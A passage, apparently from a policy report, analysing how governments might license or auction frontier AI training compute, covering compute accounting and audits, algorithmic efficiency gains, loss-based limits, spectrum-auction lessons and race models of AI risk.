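Most of the licences described so far cover the number of operations in one training run. A developer can estimate this number from the model's design before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens of training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10^26 operations.

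The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, as in the earlier cluster example. Chips in use run below their rated speed, so a regulator would also need to know how busy they were. If the developer rents its chips, the regulator can compare the developer's estimate with the cloud company's bills without seeing the model's code. This check is weaker if the developer owns its data centres.

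Deciding which compute belongs to a training run is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the compute a large model uses to write training data for a smaller one, or the compute used to repeat work after a crash. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training, which covers everything after that first stage, took 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The EU's AI Act suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of training data.

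Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^26 for post-training, 2 × 10^26 to generate data and 0.5 × 10^26 to redo work after crashes. The run counts as 8 × 10^26 operations under Heim and Koessler's rule, or 12 × 10^26 if everything is included. At the earlier auction price of $50 million for each 10^25 operations, including everything would cost the developer another $2 billion. It would also put the developer in breach of a licence for 10^27 operations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes, and they want common standards that don't penalise developers for reducing risk.

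A licence for single runs would also miss a lot of research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers.

Counting all of a company's chip-hours over a period would cover the experiments and avoid arguments about where a run begins. The regulator would need a conversion rate between different chips, but not a description of each job. But a limit on total chip-hours restricts a company's service to customers as much as its work on the next model. A limit on research alone, such as the 15 per cent cap, avoids this but requires somebody to separate research jobs from the rest.

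### Audited accounts of compute use

The most developed plan for sorting compute by use dates from November 2026. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean worked out the procedure a week later.

A company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also identify the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job launched. Entries for customers' requests would include the model, the number of tokens and a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one. The company would then convert the hours to a common unit and classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Idle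 chips would have their own category, which accounts for 7 per cent of compute in Larsen and Dean's example.

The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that are not capabilities research, drawn at random with odds proportional to the compute each used. A project that used a tenth of all compute outside capabilities research would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent draws, but a small project would usually not be drawn. Larsen and Dean propose putting the figures first in the safety framework that California already requires, and later in financial statements or a similar channel where a false figure would carry real liability.

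According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere. Almost any scheme requires a search for hidden chips. Even a simple licence for training runs fails if a developer can train in a data centre that nobody inspects.

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could misclassify research, leave machines out of its logs or have work done on somebody else's chips. Some of these errors could happen without anyone lying, since employees would have a reason to settle doubtful cases in the company's favour. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives.

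Larsen and Dean argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. This is their own projection for a proposed system, and a government should want a trial at a real company before relying on it. If the figure means 6 per cent of total compute, a company that reports 15 per cent for research might be using 21 per cent. That is 40 per cent more research compute than the cap allows, and it would shorten the year of delay estimated earlier by about three months.

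Companies may accept an auditor in their offices, but rival governments probably won't trust each other enough to allow this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would tap a data centre's network and check the declared work by rerunning it. The auditor would receive only a report in an agreed format, which would protect the company's secrets.

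Without such access, a regulator can count little more than chips and buildings. The New Indian Express compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

### The case that compute tracks risk

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that might be dangerous. Scaling laws link more compute to lower **loss**, a model's average error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. More people also rely on it, so its failures matter more.

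A developer that cuts its training compute without changing its methods will generally get a weaker model. This makes compute harder to manipulate than a test score, which a developer may be able to lower while keeping the ability the test is supposed to detect. Using more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

More recent evidence supports the link between compute and capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with about the same slope in both. The paper's theoretical model implies that halving the growth rate of compute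 would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

Comparing models within a family is useful because their methods are similar, so compute explains more of the difference between them. But a government that fixes a limit for several years can't hold methods constant.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, because every link from compute to loss, capability and harm is imperfect. They would use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models need testing, then base most safety requirements on the results. An auction relies on compute much more heavily, since the developer of a harmless model might have to abandon it if outbid for a permit, whereas the EU's rules let a provider with the same model above the threshold ask for an exception. Their argument therefore supports a notification rule better than it supports a market in compute.

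### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a permit for C operations will after t years be as useful as a permit for

effective compute = C × g^t

is today. With a threefold yearly fall, the same permit buys nine times as much effective training after two years. With a sixfold fall, it buys 36 times as much.

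Researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, gives much higher figures. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and gets a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

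Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the error bars across published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute and because tests become too easy within a few years. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training.

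The table applies some of these rates to a permit for 10^27 operations, which costs about $1.4 billion to use at the earlier $2 per chip-hour. The last two columns show the run that would produce the same capability two years later, assuming chips don't get cheaper.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective size of the permit after two years | Equivalent run after two years | Cost of that run |
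|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 times as large | 2.5 × 10^26 | $350m |
| 3-fold | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^26 | $150m |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | $39m |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 10^25 | $14m |
| 50-fold | 2,500 times | 4 × 10^23 | $0.6m |

Even if better methods only triple efficiency each year, they make up for a 6 per cent accounting error in 19 days. A government that has to choose between a more precise audit and a better estimate of efficiency should probably pay for the estimate.

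A binding cap might slow the loosening, though. Epoch AI describes evidence that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress comes from running a few such designs at larger scales, stopping the growth in scale would stop part of the progress. But those experiments used far less compute than frontier training runs, and a cap on training runs wouldn't stop developers from improving their data, which Epoch AI thinks has probably contributed more than better algorithms.

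### Gains that a training permit misses

A change in training method can quickly weaken the link between compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training methods that teach a model to reason through a problem before it answers.

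By Epoch AI's rough figures, a developer using the older approach might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. That is about a ninth of the total spending, so it would need about a ninth as many permits.

Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A limit on the company's total research compute would have covered that increase, but a limit on final training runs would have missed it, because GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more training compute again, because post-training would soon need a lot of compute too.

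Some gains in capability come after training. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a developer can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together, and they see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model. A training permit does not cover the extra thinking time or the number of models run together.

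Other developers can also learn from a finished model by training on its answers, a method called **distillation**, or by copying techniques that the leader has already proved. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. One very large licensed run can therefore help other developers catch up using runs too small to need a licence.

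### Resetting the limit at each round

Staged sales give a government a regular chance to correct for these efficiency gains. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the government has to cut each permit to a third of its size every year to hold capability steady. If it plans for a threefold improvement but the true rate is sixfold, after two years its permits allow four times as much effective training as it intended. If it plans for sixfold and the true rate is threefold, they allow only a quarter as much as intended, and the government has blocked runs that it meant to permit.

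Permits that developers can save are especially risky, because a permit saved for two years grows in effective size by the amount shown in the table. The government could reduce each permit in line with expected improvement, so that a right to 10^26 operations this year becomes a right to 3.3 × 10^25 next year. Developers would then have less reason to save permits but, as with permits that expire, more reason to rush to use them.

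Shrinking permits also create a political problem. To keep controlling the same capability, the government would have to lower the threshold above which a developer needs a permit, and many more developers can afford a $14 million run than a $1.4 billion one. Heim and Koessler note that efficiency gains can therefore be a reason to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. A higher threshold keeps small companies and universities out of the scheme, but the government has to accept more risk from what they build.

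Lifland raises a further problem, a "software overhang". If a government delays training runs but lets research into algorithms continue, improvements accumulate unused. A developer that waits two years for a licence could then apply them all at once, so its next model might be a much larger jump than usual. Someone could also steal the unused methods. These risks are a reason to limit research compute as well as training runs, although a company could still speed up suddenly if it later moved its compute back to research.

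### Licensing capability, loss or the developer

A government could avoid some of these problems by licensing capability, as measured by tests, instead of compute. A test score tracks risk more closely than compute does, and better algorithms wouldn't loosen the limit. But the timing problem with risk multipliers would be worse, because an auction winner could end up with a model it isn't allowed to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that rules triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them.

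The tests also change. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised the method behind its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A licence that allowed a certain score on such an index would have to specify the version, or a statistical revision could change what the holder had bought.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain training loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. On OpenAI's main test, which uses its own unpublished code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 40 per cent for GPT-4 to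 47 per cent for the later model. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

Loss has one large advantage over compute, which is that a developer with a better pre-training algorithm can reach a loss limit using less compute but still can't go past it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers loss to compute for this reason. But the same graph shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through post-training and reasoning, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

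Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't capture reasoning, and that developers' scores are hard to compare because developers use different data. Microsoft's AI chief also said the scores are hard to compare, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test. They worry more that a company could make a capable model score badly, so auditors would have to examine the company's algorithms and data. They still favour the limit as one part of a larger scheme. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

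Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model. In their sample wording, the rules would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. The rules could then cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of an important algorithm or sabotage by an employee. They propose this spending threshold as a trigger for oversight and don't suggest limiting the number of companies, but a government could use the same threshold to decide who needs a licence.

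Each unit would change what the government sells.

| Unit | Can a bidder know how much it needs? | Does better software loosen the limit? | What an auction would sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, quite closely | Yes | Small permits that developers can combine and trade |
| Capability score | Not reliably | No | Permission to build a model above a set score |
| Training loss | Roughly, from scaling laws | Only through gains outside pre-training | Permission to train below a set loss |
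| Developer | Yes, from its budget | It sets no limit on any model | A place among a fixed number of frontier companies |

Compute suits an auction best because the permits add up, so two permits for 10^25 operations allow a run of 2 × 10^25. Licences to reach a given loss can't be combined this way. With a loss limit, the government might auction two licences to train below a loss of 0.7 and let everyone else train down to that point. Each bidder would need only one licence, so none could win too few for its planned run, and a winner could stop at the next agreed loss and wait for approval. But developers couldn't trade fractions of a licence, and a more efficient developer would save money on chips rather than on licences.

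An auction of places for developers would be simpler to run, but each winner could train as many models as it liked. The places would be very valuable, and a newcomer would have to buy one before it could grow. The spending trigger would also become less strict over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If efficiency also tripled each year, $1 billion of compute two years from now would go as far as about $17 billion does today. A company spending less than the trigger might then build an unlicensed model as capable as today's best.

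## Would an auction give licences to the right developers?

Whichever unit a government sells, the developers that expect to gain most from it will win the auction. Economists usually consider this an advantage, because companies tend to make money by producing things people want. The argument is weaker when a developer gains by keeping a rival out, or when its model endangers people who have no part in the auction.

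### Coase and the radio spectrum

In the 1950s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided who could use each American radio frequency and for what, on the argument that stations would otherwise drown each other out. Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, replied that property owners settle similar conflicts through prices, so the FCC could auction rights to frequencies, or even give them away, as long as the holders could trade them.

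Suppose one station would gain $3 million from a stronger signal that costs its neighbour $2 million in lost audience. If the neighbour has a right to clear reception, the first station can buy its consent for between $2 million and $3 million. If the first station has a right to full power, the neighbour won't offer enough to stop it. The stronger signal goes ahead either way, so the initial right affects whether the neighbour gets paid but not how the stations use the frequency.

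Experts in communications policy mocked the idea of selling spectrum, and the industry opposed it, as Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) recount in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*. The FCC began selling licences only in July 1994.

Auctions also spare officials from judging business plans, and they raise money. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) cites estimates that every extra dollar of tax costs the economy between 17 and 56 cents in lost activity. Britain raised 39 billion euros from one spectrum auction in 2000. If those estimates applied to Britain and the revenue replaced taxes, the auction would have saved the economy roughly 7 to 22 billion euros.

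Governments often sell several licences at once in a **simultaneous ascending auction**. Each licence has its own price, which rises as companies bid, and the sale closes only when nobody wants to bid on any licence. A company that is outbid on one licence can switch to another, so similar licences end up at similar prices. If three developers each want one of two identical licences, and value it at 9, 7 and 4, the third stops bidding at 4 and the other two win at about that price, without the government needing to know any of these values.

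If the wrong company wins, it could resell its licence to the right one, but Klemperer warns that resale is usually an imperfect remedy. Buyers and sellers hide what they would accept, so some worthwhile deals never happen.

Coase's bargain between stations also depends on the neighbouring station being a single company that knows what it could lose. A dangerous AI model may put billions of people at risk, and they can't negotiate with its developer.

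### Paying to keep a rival out

The next few examples use invented numbers, which could be in billions of dollars. An established developer earns 10 if it has the market to itself and 6 if it has a rival. An entrant would earn 3 if it won the only licence on offer.

The established developer will pay up to 4 for the licence even if it has no use for it, because losing the auction would cut its profit from 10 to 6. The entrant stops bidding at 3, so the established developer wins at that price and keeps 7, which is more than the 6 it would earn by sharing the market.

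A single incumbent will win an auction like this whenever competition would reduce the two companies' combined profit, here from 10 to 9. Competition often does this because it pushes prices down. If customers would gain 5 from lower prices and better products, letting the entrant in would be worth 14 in total, compared with 10 for the monopoly. The incumbent would still win, because neither company's bid includes the customers' gain.

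The incentive to block an entrant is weaker when there are several established developers. If two of them would each lose 2 to the entrant, neither will bid 3 to stop it, although together they would lose 4. Each would prefer the other to pay, and antitrust law stops them from sharing the cost. With roughly five frontier developers today, a newcomer has a better chance than it would against a monopolist. A rule that takes back unused licences would also make blocking more expensive.

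### Selling to nobody

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study sales in which buyers care who else might win. They begin with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. By one estimate, maintaining a working arsenal would have cost over $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared where they might end up. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $900 million, including $350 million towards dismantling them, and Russia was thought to have cancelled a similar amount of debt.

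In the model, one seller offers one item to several buyers. If buyer i gets it, i gains v_i and every other buyer j loses h_ij. The loss depends on both who wins and who suffers it, and a buyer cannot avoid it by staying out of the sale. If a buyer expects the item to go otherwise to the rival whose win would cause it the largest loss, it will pay up to its own gain plus that loss.

Suppose the seller knows all these numbers. For each possible winner, it can work out the total effect on the buyers:

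total effect = v_i − (the sum of h_ij over all the other buyers)

It makes the most money by selling to the buyer with the highest total effect, or to nobody if every total is negative. Its revenue is then

revenue = the sum of every buyer's worst fear + the highest total effect (or zero if that is negative).

The winner pays its gain plus the largest loss it feared. A loser pays the largest loss it feared minus the loss it actually suffers, so the seller can collect money even from buyers who get nothing.

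For example, three developers might each value a licence at 5 and lose 3 if a rival won it. If the government sold the licence, the winner would gain 5 and the two losers would lose 6 in total, so the government earns more by not selling. It can charge each developer 3 for keeping the licence off the market, which raises 9.

An ordinary ascending auction would raise 8. Each developer would bid up to that amount, because winning brings in 5 and avoids a loss of 3. The winner would pay 8 for a licence worth 5, and each loser would lose 3, so all three would be worse off than if the government had never announced the auction. A developer that refused to bid would still lose 3 if another developer won.

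The revenue of 9 depends on a developer believing that if it refuses to pay, the government will sell to the rival it fears most. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to this threat, and expect worse results for society if it can't. A government would have trouble making the threat credible, since carrying it out would mean licensing something it would rather prevent.

The other difficulty is that the buyers in this model are also the ones harmed. The United States could pay Ukraine because it was one country with a large budget, but nobody bids for the public at an AI auction. Jehiel and colleagues note that their model could include harm to the seller, which would fit a government that acts for its citizens, but they don't analyse that case because they are interested in the buyers' effects on each other.

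### Charging the winner for expected harm

A government can account for the public's interests by charging the winning bidder for expected harm on top of its bid. Suppose developer X values a licence at 5 and would cause expected harm of 4 to other people, while developer Y values it at 4 and would cause expected harm of 1.

| Developer | Value of the licence | Expected harm | Highest bid with no charge | Highest bid with the charge |
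|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

X wins a plain auction and pays 4. The licence is worth 5 to X, but X causes harm of 4, so the net benefit is 1. With the charge, X drops out when the bidding reaches 1, and Y wins and pays its bid of 1 plus a charge of 1. The government collects 2 instead of 4, but the net benefit rises to 3.

For this to work, the regulator has to put a money value on each bidder's expected harm before the auction, though it doesn't need to know what the licence is worth to anyone. To estimate the harm, it needs to know how likely the developer's model is to cause damage, how bad the damage would be, and how far the developer's safeguards would reduce both.

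A rough estimate of harm is enough for the regulator to choose between X and Y. X is more harmful by 3, and the regulator will choose Y as long as it estimates the difference to be at least 1. It needs a better estimate to decide whether to license either of them. If X's harm were 9 and Y's were 6, Y would still be a better choice than X, but the government should license neither.

The regulator can't get this information by asking the bidders, because X would claim to be as harmless as Y. Jehiel and colleagues show that if only the buyers know how harmful they are, no set of prices can both make them report it honestly and let those reports affect who wins. The harm a buyer does to others doesn't change what the item is worth to that buyer, so two buyers who value it equally will get the best deal from the same bid and the same claim about harm, even if one is more harmful. The seller therefore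 has to rely on the average harm it expects.

In one example, there are two buyers, whose values and harms are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller that wants the most revenue sells to the buyer with the higher value, but only if that value is above 0.75. Without the harm, the cut-off would be 0.5. The seller can therefore sell to a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a harm of 0.95, even though that sale does more harm than good, but not to a buyer with a value of 0.7 and a harm of 0.1.

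The result is different if harm rises predictably with value, because the seller can infer the harm from the bid. This could easily be true of AI, since a more capable model may be both more profitable and more dangerous. If each extra unit of value came with two extra units of harm, the highest bidder would be the worst choice.

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing information, as they would for Christoph's risk multiplier. But a multiplier penalises danger less when permits are cheap. In the earlier permit auction, developer A needed 20 extra permits, which would cost $1 billion at $50 million each but almost nothing if weak demand drove the price towards zero. A charge for expected harm doesn't depend on what other bidders do.

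The charge works best for harms that are fairly common and easy to price, such as fraud or ordinary cyberattacks. Rare disasters are much harder to price. Suppose evaluators agree that a training run has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is then between $1 billion and $10 billion, while the most valuable run in the permit auction was worth $2.4 billion. Their choice of figure within that range would decide whether anyone got a licence. The bids would hardly matter, so the scheme would in effect be a scored application with the scores given in dollars.

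### What happened when Europe sold 3G licences

Spectrum auctions show how a few large companies behave when each one cares who else wins, but they can't show whether a government could put a price on a catastrophe. In 2000 and 2001, European governments sold similar licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks under different rules. Klemperer praises the British sale, but he was the main auction theorist advising the British government.

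He thinks all the auctions held in 2000 could have raised at least 300 euros per person. Several raised far less, according to his account and the figures in Klemperer's *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002).

| Sale | Licences | Bidders | Euros raised per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spring 2000 | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Germany, summer 2000 | 4 to 6, made up from 12 blocks | 7 | Over 600 |
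| Italy, October 2000 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Austria, November 2000 | 4 to 6, made up from 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland, late 2000 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | 4 | 5 | 95 |

Klemperer argues that a good auction has to attract bidders and stop them from colluding. An ascending auction can do badly at both. A weak company knows that a stronger one can always top its bid, so it may not bother to take part. The companies that do take part can use early bids to suggest how to divide the licences and later bids to punish any company that refuses.

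Britain avoided most of this with a cap of one licence per company. It had four established mobile operators and five licences, so at least one licence had to go to a newcomer, and this drew nine newcomers into the bidding. The Netherlands copied the British rules but had five operators for its five licences. The strongest potential newcomers partnered with existing operators, which left only one weak outsider, Versatel. It stopped bidding after a rival, Telfort, threatened in a letter to sue for damages if it continued. The Dutch government raised less than 3 billion euros after forecasting almost 10 billion.

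Switzerland let companies team up at the last minute. In the week before the auction, the number of bidders fell from nine to four, which matched the number of licences, and the winners paid little more than the minimum price. In Germany, one bidder told a newspaper that a competitor could use its network if the competitor failed to win a licence. Another bidder ended several bids with the digit 6, apparently to suggest that the auction should stop with six winners. Klemperer doesn't claim that any of this was illegal.

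Low revenue doesn't prove that the wrong companies won. Klemperer thinks the established Dutch operators would probably have won under better rules too, but at a higher price. In conference comments on the telecom auctions, Klemperer (2002) thinks the British licences seem to have gone to the companies that could use them best. He also suggests that some bidders in Britain and Germany cared how they did relative to their rivals, which is close to the motive of the developer that pays to keep an entrant out.

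Denmark had the same problem as the Netherlands, with four operators and four licences. It used sealed bids and kept the number of bidders secret, so the operators couldn't be sure they would each win a licence. A newcomer won one and pushed out an existing operator. The sale raised nearly twice what most analysts expected, at a time when 3G licences had lost most of their value. Sealed bids sometimes let a company win even though it values the licence less than a rival does. That is inefficient in a simple auction, but a government might welcome it if the weaker bidder would increase competition or is the safer developer.

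The evidence is discouraging for staged rounds. Britain went first and had 13 bidders, while no later sale had more than seven. By then, companies had learned which rivals they couldn't beat and had become better at forming alliances. If the same five AI developers bid every year, they will soon know as much about each other as the bidders in Switzerland did. A regulator could respond as Denmark did, set a high minimum price, and keep the right to cancel an auction if too few bidders remain. Britain kept that right. The Swiss government tried to change its rules at the last moment, but the remaining bidders successfully argued that it couldn't.

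### Winners that can't pay

Auctions can also favour the most reckless bidder. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing to developer G, and is certainly worth 6 to developer H. If G can hand the licence back without paying, it will bid up to 10, because somebody else bears the loss. G will then outbid H and default half the time. If the winner has to pay in advance, G will bid no more than 5, and H will win.

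The risk is real in a market where values change quickly. European telecom shares lost over two thirds of their value between the British and Danish auctions. In 2001 the Finnish company Sonera returned a Norwegian 3G licence to the government for free and wrote off its investment. Sonera had won that licence through an application rather than an auction, so judging applications doesn't solve the problem either. Klemperer also thinks the German rules could have led a winner to default, because a company might have kept bidding in the hope of being one of five operators and then found itself one of six.

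An AI developer that runs out of money may be more dangerous than a phone company that does, because it could cut its security staff or sell its model to a less careful owner. Requiring developers to pay in advance reduces that risk but favours rich companies, as deposits do in a licensing round.

### How many licences to issue

How many developers win licences may matter more than which ones do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

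According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every company, even those that stayed out of the race. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

There is also a critical number of companies above which they no longer expect to gain from AGI. They expect to lose but race anyway, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part. The three developers that each bid 8 for a licence worth 5 are in a similar trap.

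The number of licences affects how much compute each one should allow. In the model, giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes the outcome safer when there are few companies, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. Under a licensing scheme, that would mean a few generous licences instead of many small ones.

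Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where each new lab brings its own compute. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, p is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and k is how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it. The first part grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the second because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from.

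With three labs, Gan uses 0.25 per cent for r, 0.075 for k and 0.5 for p, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent a month. The table shows the results for the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
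| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common limit | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chooses k so that three racing labs spend half their compute on capabilities research. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. If three racing labs have a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a common limit reduces that chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

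The comparison between the rows is still useful. Going from three labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common limit on three labs cuts it by 69. A government that can enforce such a limit therefore has much less reason to exclude anyone. The model also suggests that picking a careful winner at auction has a limited effect. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common limit and the others don't have to, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a company that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

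In other models, restraint is more feasible without a legal limit or a small fixed number of companies. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, although a race becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time. When they are level, both pause if their AI is only slightly beyond what is safe, but they race if it is far beyond. Two licence holders might therefore slow down voluntarily if they start early enough.

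Gan also finds that if all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow as much as under a common limit. A government could make publication a condition of the licence and issue more licences. But foreign developers would read the findings too, and a company that kept some research private would again have a reason to race.

Gan's calculation leaves out customers, who would pay higher prices under a monopoly, and anyone who objects to one company controlling the most capable AI. It makes a monopoly look ideal because, with a single lab, the hurdle falls to 0.25 per cent, the same as under the common limit. A monopolist would also be hard to discipline. Klemperer suggests that the Dutch government may have let Telfort's threat go unpunished because excluding the company would have ended the auction immediately. A government that depends on a single AI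 developer, perhaps for its own defence, would find it even harder to suspend that developer's licence.

Governments shouldn't let revenue decide the number of licences either. In the earlier example, a monopoly earned 10 and two competitors earned 9 between them, so a treasury could raise more by selling one licence than two. Germany left the number partly to the bidders, who could combine 12 blocks of spectrum into four to six licences. Klemperer objects that the result then depends on the companies' profits rather than on what is good for their customers. He also criticises an Italian rule that let the government withdraw a licence if too few companies applied, because it would have made the phone market less competitive just to make the auction look better.

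With about five serious bidders, offering two or three licences would keep the bidding competitive because some bidders would have to lose. Italy had only one more bidder than licences, and one bidder quit within two days. A government that took Gan's higher figures seriously could issue two or three licences, reserve one for a newcomer and put the same limit on all of them. If it thought the danger was closer to the researchers' 5 to 10 per cent, excluding developers would bring less benefit, and the harm to competition would be a reason to license all five.

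## Have staged rounds and caps controlled pace elsewhere?

A government that licenses two or three developers this year also has to decide when to license more. Holding licences back controls the pace only if it slows development. Governments have released rights in stages for North Sea oil, carbon emissions and data centres, and found it easier to control how many rights they issued than how fast companies used them.

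### How the North Sea rounds work

Britain and Norway divided their parts of the seabed into numbered blocks and began licensing them in rounds, Britain in 1964 and Norway in 1965. A company applies for the blocks it wants and offers a work programme, mostly surveys and exploration wells. Under the British terms reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *26 West of Shetland Blocks Awarded* (1995), a winner had six years to complete its promised work, then had to surrender half the area and could keep the rest for up to 30 years.

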